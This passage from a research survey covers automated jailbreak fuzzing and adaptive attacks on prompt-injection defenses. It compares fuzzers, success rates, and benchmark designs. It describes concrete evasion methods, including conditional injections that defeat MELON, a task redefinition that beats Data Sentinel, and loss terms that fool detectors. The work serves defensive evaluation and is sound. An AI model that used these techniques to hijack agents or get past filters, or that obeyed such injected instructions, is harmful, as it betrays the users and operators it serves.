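A smaller $\tau$ concentrates the search on the best candidates. With $\tau = 0.2$, a variant that scores 0.5 gets about seven times as many offspring as one that scores 0.9. The copy ranks the target's refusals, which otherwise all look alike.

The table gives the percentage of HarmBench goals achieved within a fixed number of queries per goal. All three targets are from 2024 or earlier.

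| Target | GPTFuzzer, 25 queries | TAP, 25 queries | PAIR, 25 queries | TriageFuzz, 10 queries | TriageFuzz, 25 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52 | 58 | 74 | 68 | 94 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 52 | 61.5 | 50 | 84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 24.5 | 28 | 47.5 | 80.5 |

GPTFuzzer did worst on the two targets where early successes were rare, as expected of a program that learns only from successes. The method depends on different models ranking prompts similarly by refusal score. Chen and colleagues report rank correlations close to 0.9 between models' scores, but on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. If the two groups were equal in size, telling them apart would be enough to give a correlation of 0.75, so the models may agree much less about which harmful prompts come closest to being answered. The success rates are better evidence that the ranking helps.

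*NeuronFuzz* (Xu, Roslan and colleagues, 2026) takes the score from inside the target model, which requires access to its weights. The researchers put harmful and harmless requests into the same templates and find neurons that respond to the harmful request regardless of the template. A small classifier turns the activity of these neurons into an alarm score between 0 and 1. The fuzzer can compute this score once the model has processed the prompt, without waiting for a reply, and can use gradients to find which words in the template to change. NeuronFuzz found jailbreaks for 76% to 100% of goals on five models. Templates optimized this way also worked on six commercial models, with an average success rate of 44%.

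Both programs use a score to guide the search, but neither score measures coverage in AFL's sense. A low alarm score means that a prompt is close to succeeding, but it doesn't measure how much the prompt differs from earlier ones. A fuzzer that follows such a score can use its whole budget on variants of one idea.

### One winner for each kind of attack

MAP-Elites, an algorithm Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, selects candidates for variety as well as quality. The designer defines a grid of categories, and each cell holds the best candidate of its kind. A new candidate competes only with the one already in its cell, so a mediocre but unusual candidate survives and can become the parent of something better.

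Samvelyan and colleagues applied this to jailbreaks in *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), using a grid of ten subject areas by ten attack styles. Their program took a prompt from the grid, had a language model rewrite it for another cell, and kept the new prompt if a judge preferred it to the one already there. The resulting prompts succeeded more than 90% of the time on every model tested, including versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The method also did better than a version that wrote each prompt from scratch, which suggests that prompts from one cell are useful starting points for others, but is weaker evidence that the grid itself helps.

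A grid is closer to coverage than GPTFuzzer's pool, because an empty cell is worth filling even with a weak prompt. But AFL gets its edges from the program under test, while the grid's designer chooses the categories in advance, so the grid can't reveal a kind of attack that nobody thought to include. The grid also classifies prompts by what the attacker wrote, not by what happened inside the target, so prompts in ten different cells may exploit the same weakness.

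### A crash and a judge's opinion

A fuzzer needs an *oracle*, a way to tell whether an input caused a failure. For AFL this is usually a crash, which is unambiguous, although testers may still have to work out whether an attacker could exploit it. A jailbreak fuzzer relies on a judge, which can be wrong. Yu and colleagues' classifier agreed with human labels 96% of the time, but it counted 2.7% of the replies that humans had labeled unsuccessful as successful jailbreaks.

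This sounds accurate enough, but a fuzzer asks the judge thousands of times and builds on the answers. When GPTFuzzer attacks 100 questions at once, a template enters the pool if the judge approves even one reply. If mistakes were independent, a template that never worked would get in with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.027)^{100} \approx 94\%$$

The real figure is probably lower, because a plain refusal is easy to recognize and mistakes cluster on borderline replies. Still, requiring two or three approvals would be an easy precaution. *Papillon* (2024), a jailbreak fuzzer that starts with an empty pool, uses two judges in sequence, one to look for harmful content and the other to check that the reply answers the question.

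Counting distinct failures is harder too. AFL treats a crash as new if the run followed an edge that no earlier crash had followed, or missed one that all earlier crashes had followed. Jailbreaking a model through a commercial service leaves no such trace, so although TurboFuzzLLM found 38 working templates for GPT-4o, nobody can say how many distinct weaknesses they exploit.

### Cost, randomness and memory

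AFL runs tests so quickly that it can flip bits without any model of what they mean. It loads the program once and copies it for each test, and its default time limit for a run is five times the program's usual running time, rounded up to 20 milliseconds. A jailbreak fuzzer usually has to run an attacker model, a target and a judge for every attempt. Yu and colleagues used more than 300 million tokens of ChatGPT queries in their experiments. TurboFuzzLLM was limited to 4,000 queries in total, whereas AFL's queue, which holds only the inputs worth keeping, typically grows to between 1,000 and 10,000.

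Software usually follows the same path when given the same input again, so a saved crash is easy to reproduce. Commercial language models normally generate text partly at random. If a template works one time in ten, a fuzzer that tries it once on one question will discard it nine times out of ten. Researchers often avoid this problem by making the target always output its most likely next word, as Chen and colleagues did. An attacker may not have that option on a deployed service, where results may differ.

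Copying the program also gives AFL a clean start for each test. AFL++ can skip the copying and run many inputs in one process, but only if each run leaves almost nothing behind. A new conversation gives a jailbreak fuzzer a similar clean start with the model, but the provider may still act on repeated failed attempts. This is why Chen and colleagues tested with so few queries.

### Can a developer patch a jailbreak?

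When a fuzzer finds a bug, a programmer can often trace it to a few lines of code. Correcting those lines stops every input that relied on the mistake, and rerunning the input that caused the crash confirms the fix. A language model has no such lines to correct, so developers usually train it on examples of the attack.

Yu and colleagues describe a template that worked on one version of ChatGPT and failed on the next. Adding text to the beginning made it work again. The update had blocked the template without removing the weakness it exploited.

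Goel and colleagues measured how much such training helps. They took 1,171 prompts that had succeeded against Gemma 7B, paired each with a safe reply, and trained the model on the pairs. TurboFuzzLLM then succeeded on 26% of goals instead of 100%. Each success took 76 queries instead of 7, which makes an attack more expensive for anyone who pays per query.

Retraining also achieved much less than a software patch would. In a second test, Goel and colleagues reused the old templates on 100 goals from another benchmark without any new fuzzing. At least one template still worked on 35% of the goals, even though 971 of the training prompts came from those same templates and goals. They didn't report whether the retrained model refused more harmless requests, which is the most obvious way this kind of training can go wrong.

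## What happened when published defenses faced tailored search?

Goel and colleagues tested their retrained model with a single fuzzer. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defenses, choosing for each the attack they thought most likely to break it. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the twelve were near zero, but under the new attacks most of the rates were above 90%. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and their paper appeared at USENIX Security in 2026.

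### Twelve defenses and their attackers

Nasr and colleagues used HarmBench to test RPO and Circuit Breakers, which are meant to stop jailbreaks. They tested the other ten defenses against prompt injection, mostly on AgentDojo. In AgentDojo, an agent uses email, a calendar and similar tools for a user, and some of the data it reads contains an attacker's instructions. Software checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's task, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of a reply.

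| Family | Defense | How it works | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Search, people |
| Prompting | Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search, people |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds a protective text found with gradients | Reinforcement learning, gradients |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreak examples | Reinforcement learning |
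| Training | StruQ | Trains the model to keep instructions and data apart | Reinforcement learning |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer answers that ignore injected instructions | Search, people |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard | Small classifiers flag suspicious text | Search, people |
| Filtering | Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | Search, people |
| Secret check | Data Sentinel | Tests whether a model can still repeat a hidden key after reading the text | Reinforcement learning |
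| Secret check | MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and compares its tool calls | Search, people |

### The attacker that trains

The reinforcement-learning attacker was a closed-source language model without safety training. It received the methods section of the paper that proposed the defense, then worked as follows:

1. It sent a candidate text to the defended system and received the response.
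2. A scoring function written for that defense graded the result.
3. The attacker considered the response and the score, and wrote a new candidate. A session had five rounds, and its best score counted.
4. After 32 separate sessions on the same sample, GRPO adjusted the attacker's weights to favor what had worked in the better sessions.

That makes 160 attempts per sample. Most of the scoring functions used *perplexity*, which measures how improbable a given text is according to a model. For Data Sentinel, the attacker had to make the target do a different task while the detector went on repeating its secret key, so the score had two parts:

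$$\text{score} = \text{PPL}_{\text{target}}(\text{attacker's answer}) + 1.5 \times \text{PPL}_{\text{detector}}(\text{secret key})$$

A lower score is better for the attacker. Calculating it requires the models' word probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, so these results assume more access than an ordinary user has.

The attack succeeded in every case against StruQ, Circuit Breakers and Data Sentinel, and in 98% of cases against RPO, where a gradient attack reached 96%. Data Sentinel's designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, including some they considered adaptive. The model's assigned task was to sort texts by sentiment. The successful attack redefined that task, making sentiment one clue in deciding whether a text was spam, rather than trying to make the model drop it. The detector still repeated its key, and accuracy on the attacker's task was above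 80% in both directions, about the same as with no defense.

The attacker mentioned earlier, which raised its score by repeating a string until the target was likely to echo it, was attacking StruQ. StruQ's designers measure whether an attacker can make the model print a chosen phrase, and in this experiment the attacker could choose both the phrase and the text around it. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to rule out such false successes.

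### The attacker that searches

The second automated attacker keeps a database of past attempts instead of updating its weights. A controller picks some of them, a *mutator* (Gemini 2.5 Pro) rewrites them, and the attacker inserts the new versions into the data the target agent reads. It makes up to 800 queries per scenario. The controller uses MAP-Elites, with cells for length and diversity, but the researchers doubt that this choice mattered much.

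They found the score the hardest part to design. AgentDojo reports only whether an attack worked, so all candidates get the same score until one succeeds. Until then, the search amounts to guessing, much as it did for the fuzzer that had to match four bytes at once.

A separate *critic* model therefore read each of the agent's responses and graded it from 1 to 10. The mutator received the response and its grade. When the defense was a filter, the mutator also received the filter's confidence score.

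### Results on AgentDojo

The table covers 80 scenarios, each counted as a success if any of the 800 queries worked. The static attack is a fixed template that comes with the benchmark. The medians count queries up to the first success and leave out scenarios where the search failed, so they make the harder targets look easier than they were.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | Median queries | User tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini: search | Median queries |
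|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% | 82 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% | 76 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% | 71% | 110 |

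Meta SecAlign isn't in the table because it is a separate model, trained from Llama 3.3 70B. Its designers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search reached 96%, compared with 100% against the original Llama model. The training raised the median number of queries from 14 to 37, a real but small added difficulty for the attacker.

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, only PIGuard and MELON went from zero to a high attack success rate, so the often-repeated summary that success went from nearly zero to over 90% is a little too neat. The static template already worked against Spotlighting 28% of the time on that model, almost as often as with no defense. Nasr and colleagues mention static rates "as low as 1%" for the two prompting defenses, but that figure matches Spotlighting combined with Meta SecAlign, which is itself a defense.

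PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but with it the agent completed only 39% of users' tasks when nobody was attacking, compared with 74% without it. Blocking a lot of harmless text can't fully explain this resistance, because Protect AI's filter was just as disruptive and let through 90% of attacks. Nobody knows whether PIGuard would keep its advantage if its operators tuned it to interfere less.

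GPT-5 Mini was much harder to attack. The static template never worked on it, and with no added defense it resisted the search better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with any defense except PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues believe that running several searches in parallel would break it too, but they didn't test this. Spotlighting cut the attack's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, a gap that is unlikely to be chance with 80 scenarios. This seems to contradict their conclusion that prompting defenses offer no improvement over an undefended model. A weak defense may still help a model that already resists most injections.

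The search tried encodings, foreign languages, fake system messages and other disguises, but the researchers noticed no completely new strategy among them. One common approach was to present the attacker's task as a step the agent had to finish before it could do what the user wanted.

### How much does tailoring add?

A strong general attack might have broken these defenses without any knowledge of how they worked. When Nasr and colleagues tested MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios when the mutator knew nothing about the defense, and in 95% when it had MELON's paper and code.

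The extra information mattered because *MELON*, published as a "provable defense", relies on the observation that a hijacked agent's next action depends less on the user's task and more on the attacker's. MELON therefore runs the agent a second time, with the user's request replaced by a request to summarize. If the same tool call appears in both runs, MELON treats the call as the result of an instruction in the data. With this information, the mutator quickly wrote conditional injections, which applied during the user's task but not during a summary. The agent's action then depended on the user's task, so the two runs no longer matched.

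In March 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues tested eight defenses against tailored attacks in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. The agents were built from two small models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B. The attacker had the weights of both the agent and the defense, and used Greedy Coordinate Gradient or a related method to optimize a string placed beside the injected instruction.

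Each kind of defense called for a different objective. Against a detector, the attacker minimized a combined loss:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{attack}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{detect}}$$

The first term falls as the agent becomes more likely to call the attacker's tool, and the second falls as the detector becomes more likely to pass the text. Carlini and Wagner combined a classifier and detector in much the same way in 2017. One detector caught 61% of the original injections, but only 1% of the optimized ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

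To get past a defense that paraphrases incoming text, the attacker needed one string that worked on the agent and another that made the paraphraser reproduce the first. Getting past a filter that rejects gibberish required a string that read like ordinary language.

All the tailored attacks succeeded more than half the time. With no defense and no optimized string, the injections had worked on 56% of the 100 test cases for Vicuna and 9% for Llama. The rise from 9% overstates what tailoring did, because an optimized string would probably have raised the rate on an undefended Llama as well. A better comparison is between strings optimized with and without the defense in place:

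| Defense | Agent | String optimized without the defense | String optimized against the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish filter | Vicuna 7B | 24% | 76% |
| Gibberish filter | Llama 3 8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna 7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama 3 8B | 8% | 54% |

Tailoring added 26 to 52 percentage points. These two defenses were designed specifically to stop optimized strings, so the gain may be smaller for others. Zhan and colleagues optimized the strings only for the agent's first action. Attacks that needed a second step, such as finding private data and then sending it away, worked less often. They didn't test combinations of defenses or measure the effect on ordinary use.

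### People against the search

Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed injections into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and scored more points for shorter attacks. They didn't know which agents had a defense, but together they beat every challenge.

The researchers ran the search on 29 of the same scenarios. It succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries, while the participants as a group succeeded in all of them. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two had lower success rates than the search.

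Nasr and colleagues give several reasons to be careful with this comparison. Hundreds of people attacked a typical scenario, each starting afresh, while the search had a single run. Its results varied a lot between runs, so restarting would probably have helped. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others. And with only 29 scenarios, the best person's lead over the search is about two scenarios. The competition does show that the search missed attacks people could find, which is a good reason not to treat a failed search as a sign that a defense is safe.

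The share of *submissions* that succeeded is harder to interpret. The competition ran each scenario with and without the defense, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 44% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting, compared with 29% without it. A likely cause is that people who had found a working attack kept submitting shorter versions of it for more points. Spotlighting itself probably didn't make attacks easier. With MELON, the share fell as expected, from 11.1% to 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on.

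### What the twelve failures establish

Nasr and colleagues wanted to show that the original tests were misleading, and their method is sound for that purpose. A defense that fails against even one realistic attacker isn't robust, so it is fair to pick the best attack for each defense. They deliberately set no tight limit on computation, arguing that a defense that can be broken in a day on rented hardware offers no lasting protection.

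The same choices make the results unsuitable for ranking defenses. The attacks, benchmarks and definitions of success all differed, so attack success rates of 100% against Circuit Breakers and 71% against PIGuard don't show which defense is better. The rates also don't measure how often a criminal would succeed, since few people who plant text on a web page get to see the results of 800 attempts.

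The study also left out *plan-then-execute* designs such as CaMeL. These agents use only the user's request to decide which tools to call, before reading any untrusted data, so injected text can't add a step to the plan. Most attacks in the chosen scenarios would have failed automatically. But these agents can't do tasks where the next step depends on what they read, such as carrying out the requests in an email. Nasr and colleagues suggest testing these designs on such tasks.

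### Replies and repeat tests

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues accepted the criticism in a revised version of *Meta SecAlign* (2025), which cites the new attacks and describes their model as "still vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks". Their own gradient attack made the 70B model print an attacker's chosen word in 47% of cases, compared with 98% for the undefended model. Their co-author David Wagner had also co-written the 2017 and 2018 papers that broke image-classifier defenses, so knowing that history evidently doesn't make a robust defense easy to build.

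Jinyuan Jia, who helped design Data Sentinel, later worked on attacks. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker that receives only the target's outputs, and found leading defenses vulnerable across 13 benchmarks. Few attacks succeed early in such training, so their method keeps the attacker exploring and gives extra weight to the attempts that work. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports that a trained attacker also got some attacks past Meta SecAlign's 70B model, which had stopped nearly all fixed templates.

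Tailoring an attack also takes less expertise than it used to. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, AI coding assistants such as Claude Code read the code of Data Sentinel, MELON and a third defense, worked out their hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote attacks based on them. Attack success rates rose by up to 50–60%.

The largest repeat test produced much less dramatic results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* covers seven of the twelve defenses on two small models, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, and uses six adaptive attacks, including a search with Nasr and colleagues' default settings. On Qwen3, the most successful static attack on each defense worked 22% of the time on average, compared with 42% for the most successful adaptive attack. On Llama, the difference was only 11.5 percentage points.

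This is weak evidence that the defenses were better than they had looked, because the attacks often failed even with no defense. The six attacks succeeded on average only 32% of the time on undefended Qwen3 and 14% on undefended Llama, even though the researchers had picked 40 test cases where those models were known to be vulnerable. In the 2025 study, the search broke undefended Gemini and Llama 70B models every time. Small models may also not be capable enough to carry out an attacker's task, since these two completed only 62% and 48% of users' tasks when nobody was attacking.

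### A defense designed with adaptive attacks in mind

The same paper proposes a defense, RETA, which trains the agent to reason before each tool call about whether the call follows from the user's request. An attacker model generates the training examples and is rewarded both for success and for strategies that differ from earlier ones.

None of the six attacks succeeded on more than 7.5% of cases (3 of 40) against RETA, and the agent's performance on ordinary tasks barely changed. When training used only static examples, the search succeeded 50% of the time. Training with the generated examples lowered this to 17.5%, and the full method lowered it to 7.5%.

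These are good results, with some caveats. On Llama, RETA's lead over Meta SecAlign is three successes in 240 attempts. The attacker that generated the training examples practiced only on the undefended model, whereas the adversarial training that worked for images generated new attacks against the model as it improved. The six attacks were existing programs, and none was written to target RETA's reasoning step. That step has a visible weakness, since in some failures the agent wrote that an instruction was untrusted and then followed it anyway.

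Testing practice has at least improved. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), which presents another defense, trained a separate attacker against each defended model before reporting results.

### Stronger models, stronger attackers

By late 2026, developers had built much more resistance into the models themselves. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports a search run at Google DeepMind against Gemini 3.6 Flash with all of Google's additional defenses. The attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries. The 2025 study used the same number of scenarios, and its attacker succeeded in half of them within 13 queries against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two studies used different attackers and protections, but the change is still large.

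Kurakin and colleagues then made the test harder for the models. They switched off the filters around the Gemini models and wrote 100 scenarios in which the attacker wants a harmless but unrelated tool call, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a task about booking a tutor. A model can refuse a harmful instruction because it recognizes the harm, so harmless goals better test whether it follows instructions it should ignore. Each attempt earned 0.4 for calling the right tool and up to 0.6 more for the right details, which let the search detect partial progress.

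The attacker was a group of 16 agents in eight teams. The agents shared notes and a list of the best attempts, and each could test 20 candidates. With Gemini 4 Argon running the agents, the shares of scenarios in which the attack succeeded were:

| Target | Within 150 queries | Within 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
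| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

The attacker model mattered as much as the target. When any of the three Flash models ran the agents, the attack never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries. A developer who had tested only with those attackers would have reported an attack success rate of zero.

The attacker also succeeded much more often when it could learn from one scenario to the next. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, Argon's agents succeeded in 65% of scenarios within 150 queries when they began each one with no record of earlier successes, and in 95% when they could add successful strategies to a shared database as they went.

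The same paper suggests that human attackers may be running out of ideas, because fewer than 1% of the attacks from a large public competition worked against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But those were transferred attacks, which people had written earlier and the testers replayed. A static test like this gives little evidence of what the same people could do if they attacked the new models directly.

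### Defenses outside the model

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that made over 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine differently protected systems. It eventually got past every defense that relied on the model to guard its own secrets. The only defense that held up was ordinary application code that checked each reply before the user received it, with no leaks in 15,000 attempts. The task suited this defense because a program can search a reply for a known secret. Writing a rule that recognizes every email an assistant shouldn't send would be much harder.

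Comparable testing of CaMeL and similar designs has barely begun. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing CaMeL and Progent, a tool that checks an agent's actions against fixed rules. The attacker knows the rules and can target whatever they depend on, for example by faking the labels that record where data came from or persuading the user to approve a bad action. According to the paper, nobody knew as of June 2026 whether these defenses would keep success near zero under strong, optimized attack. If they do, they are a real advance on the twelve.

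## What does a fixed set of prompts miss?

The static and adaptive attacks in the last section often differed in several ways, including the attacker model, the number of queries and what the attacker knew about the defense. Any of these could explain why the adaptive attacks did better. Jain and colleagues kept the attackers, targets and tasks the same and changed one condition at a time.

Their benchmark has 21 scenarios in which a model does an everyday job, such as reviewing code, answering support tickets or listing the action items from a meeting. The attacker writes part of the text the model reads, and tries to get it to leak a secret or make a wrong decision. The judge is ordinary software, which usually checks particular fields of the model's output. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models, including themselves. Each combination of scenario, attacker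 and target had five battles, for a total of 21 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 945.

### Fifteen rounds against a target that forgets

A battle lasts up to 15 rounds. The attacker works like someone who opens a new chat for each attempt and takes notes, but it also gets feedback from the judge. The table gives the percentage of battles the attackers had won by a given round.

| Rounds counted | Opus 4.6 as target | GPT-5.4 as target | Gemini 2.5 Pro as target |
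|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 13.0 |
| 15 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 16.8 |

(These are the revised figures. Jain and colleagues gave a range of 8.3% to 19.0% in their ICML 2026 abstract.)

A tester who scored only the first message would have found almost nothing wrong with any of the three. The total number of successes was also still rising when the battles ended. Of the 108 successes, 23 came in the last five rounds, though only two of those were against Opus.

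The first-round figures in the first row of the table make static testing look worse than it has to be. They are low partly because the researchers aimed for scenarios that took an attacker 5 to 12 rounds to win, and considered a scenario that fell to the first message a poor test. An opening message is also a single untried guess, while a good static set contains attacks that have worked before.

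### Learning, or just more tries?

An attacker would win more often with 15 attempts than with one, even if it learned nothing between them. Attackers won 3 of the 945 battles in the first round. If every later round had been equally likely to succeed, attackers would have won about 4.7% of battles within 15 rounds, less than half the actual 11.4%. But three successes are too few to estimate the first-round rate precisely, so the gap only hints that attackers learned from earlier attempts.

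Jain and colleagues tested the question directly on three scenarios, with Opus and GPT-5.4 as both attackers and targets. One group of attackers had the usual record of earlier attempts and replies, while a second group also had 15 attempts but couldn't see that record. The attackers with the record won 13 of 36 battles, and those without it won none.

So extra tries alone can't explain the gain on these scenarios, but the size of the effect is much less certain. Zero wins in 36 battles is compatible with a true win rate of almost 10%. In two of the 13 wins, the target had approved code that the attacker had already repaired, which is hardly a failure. Opus was the attacker in 11 of the 13, so the result mostly reflects how well one model learns.

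Memory also lets the attacker see how the target responded and avoid sending the same thing again, and this control doesn't separate the two benefits. Testing an attacker that could read its own earlier messages but not the replies would show how much each contributes. Whoever writes a static set can also avoid repetition by making the prompts different, so a varied list might do better than the attacker without memory did.

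### A target that remembers

The next control gave the target a memory too. Opus attacked all three models on three scenarios and won 57.4% of battles against fresh targets, but only 31.5% against targets that kept the conversation. Most of the drop came from one scenario, in which the target extracts action items from a meeting transcript. The attacker's wins fell from 13 of 18 to 1 in that scenario, and from 18 of 36 to 16 in the other two combined.

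What the attacker had been told about the target made an even bigger difference:

| | Target forgets | Target remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker told that the target forgets | 57.4% | 31.5% |
| Attacker told that the target remembers | 3.7% | 14.8% |

Changing the attacker's instructions cut its success rate from 57.4% to 3.7% against the same target, which keeps no memory between messages. Perhaps the attacker spread its request over several messages, which doesn't help when each message reaches a fresh session. A tester who had written the second set of instructions would have reported that these models were quite safe. If both attackers have correct information, the rates to compare are 57.4% and 14.8%, so the benefit of memory looks larger than the headline result suggests.

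### Replaying saved attacks

A static benchmark usually consists of attacks that worked on some earlier model. To test how well such attacks work when reused, Jain and colleagues replayed the complete sequence of inputs from each of 62 successful battles three times against every target, using a fresh session each time. The replays succeeded in 67.2% of trials on the target where the attack was found and 11.8% of trials on the other targets.

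| Attack found on | Replayed on Opus 4.6 | Replayed on GPT-5.4 | Replayed on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (12 sequences) | 44% | 14% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 (12 sequences) | 3% | 69% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (38 sequences) | 3% | 5% | 74% |

Attacks found on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini as often as on GPT-5.4 itself. This pair accounts for 26 of the 44 successes on other targets. Without it, the average success rate on other targets falls to 5.4%.

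If someone built a benchmark from these sequences, its scores would depend heavily on which model the attacks were found on. When each model is tested only on attacks found on the other two, Opus fails 2.7% of trials and Gemini 40.3%, a fifteenfold difference, even though live attackers beat Gemini only about twice as often as they beat Opus. When every model is tested on all 62 sequences, Gemini fails 60.8% of trials, largely because 38 of the sequences were found on Gemini.

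Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem in their own benchmark, *NRT-Bench*, which replays attacks on a team of AI agents running a simulated nuclear plant. The original attacker read the team's responses while writing its messages, but the replay sends the same messages whatever the new team does. Lee and colleagues warn that their collection may lean toward the weaknesses of the model it was developed on, and that it doesn't estimate how badly a model would do against an attacker adapting to that model.

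NIST found the same problem when it tested an older model, an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model resisted existing hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but the attack success rate rose sharply once testers developed new attacks for it.

### Do attacks on strong models carry over to weak ones?

Other studies found much more transfer, at least in one direction. In a public competition, 464 people attempted about 272,000 indirect prompt injections against 13 models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on those models and two more. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on each of the others between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5.

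Web agents show a similar pattern. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports that injections found on GPT-5 worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, while many of those found on weaker models failed on the strongest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that, in an earlier competition, models from the same company tended to share weaknesses.

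This suggests building static sets from attacks on the most robust model available. That works if whatever breaks a strong model also breaks weaker ones. The results from Jain and colleagues only partly support this assumption. Attacks on GPT-5.4 carried over to Gemini, and few attacks on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4. But attacks on Opus rarely worked on Gemini, even though Gemini lost more than twice as many battles overall.

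In the power-plant benchmark, the models mostly failed on different attacks. Lee and colleagues replayed 149 attack sessions against four teams, each built from a different model. Depending on the model, the team lost a critical safety function in 8.7% to 12.1% of the sessions. A third of the sessions caused such a loss in at least one team, but none did so in all four.

Some old attacks also work on newer, more capable models. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) collected 208,095 distinct prompts from a contest in which people attacked an email assistant running on Phi-3 medium or GPT-4o mini. Saved attacks from the contest later made GPT-5 mini take the forbidden action 47% of the time and GPT-5 about 23% of the time. GPT-5 had failed at most 0.2% of the time on agent benchmarks built from templates. The replay measured only whether the model took the action, so a filter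 might have stopped some of these emails.

One fixed set can therefore be far better than another. The contest emails probably lasted better than a few templates because hundreds of people wrote them and many read like ordinary work messages. But the contest had only one main goal, to make the assistant send an email, so its high rates may not carry over to other kinds of task.

### The same average, opposite weaknesses

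In the main experiment by Jain and colleagues, Opus lost 25 of 315 battles, GPT-5.4 lost 30, and Gemini lost 53. The difference between Opus and GPT-5.4 is well within chance. But results on individual scenarios don't support the conclusion that these two are equally safe and Gemini is worse.

In one, the target is a coding assistant with a previous user's password in its context, and the attacker tries to get the password. In another, the target decides whether a conference should accept a weak paper, and the attacker tries to get it accepted by writing the authors' reply to the reviewers. The researchers later repeated both with more battles.

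| Scenario | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password, main experiment | 9 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Password, repeat | 30 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Paper, main experiment | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Paper, repeat | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 26 of 60 |

Averaged over both scenarios in the repeat, attackers succeeded 25% of the time against Opus and 24% against Gemini. These averages give no reason to prefer either model, but the results for each scenario suggest that Opus is the worse choice for a coding assistant and Gemini is the worse choice for a paper reviewer.

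The researchers chose these scenarios for the repeat after seeing the first results. Results chosen for being extreme usually shrink when the experiment is repeated, and the two high rates each fell by ten percentage points. The contrast still appeared in new battles, which makes it one of the study's firmer findings, but the repeat doesn't show how common such contrasts are. Across all 21 scenarios, there was little consistency in which model was weakest. Kendall's $W$, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for full agreement, was only 0.13.

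A defense can have a misleading average too. The researchers added a paragraph to the targets' instructions, telling them to distrust later additions that contradict the original material. Over six scenarios, this lowered the attack success rate from 41% to 26% of battles. In the paper scenario, the attacker's wins fell from 13 of 45 to none, while in the password scenario they stayed at exactly 18 of 45. An improvement of 15 points describes neither. (A small pilot found no loss of helpfulness on harmless tasks.)

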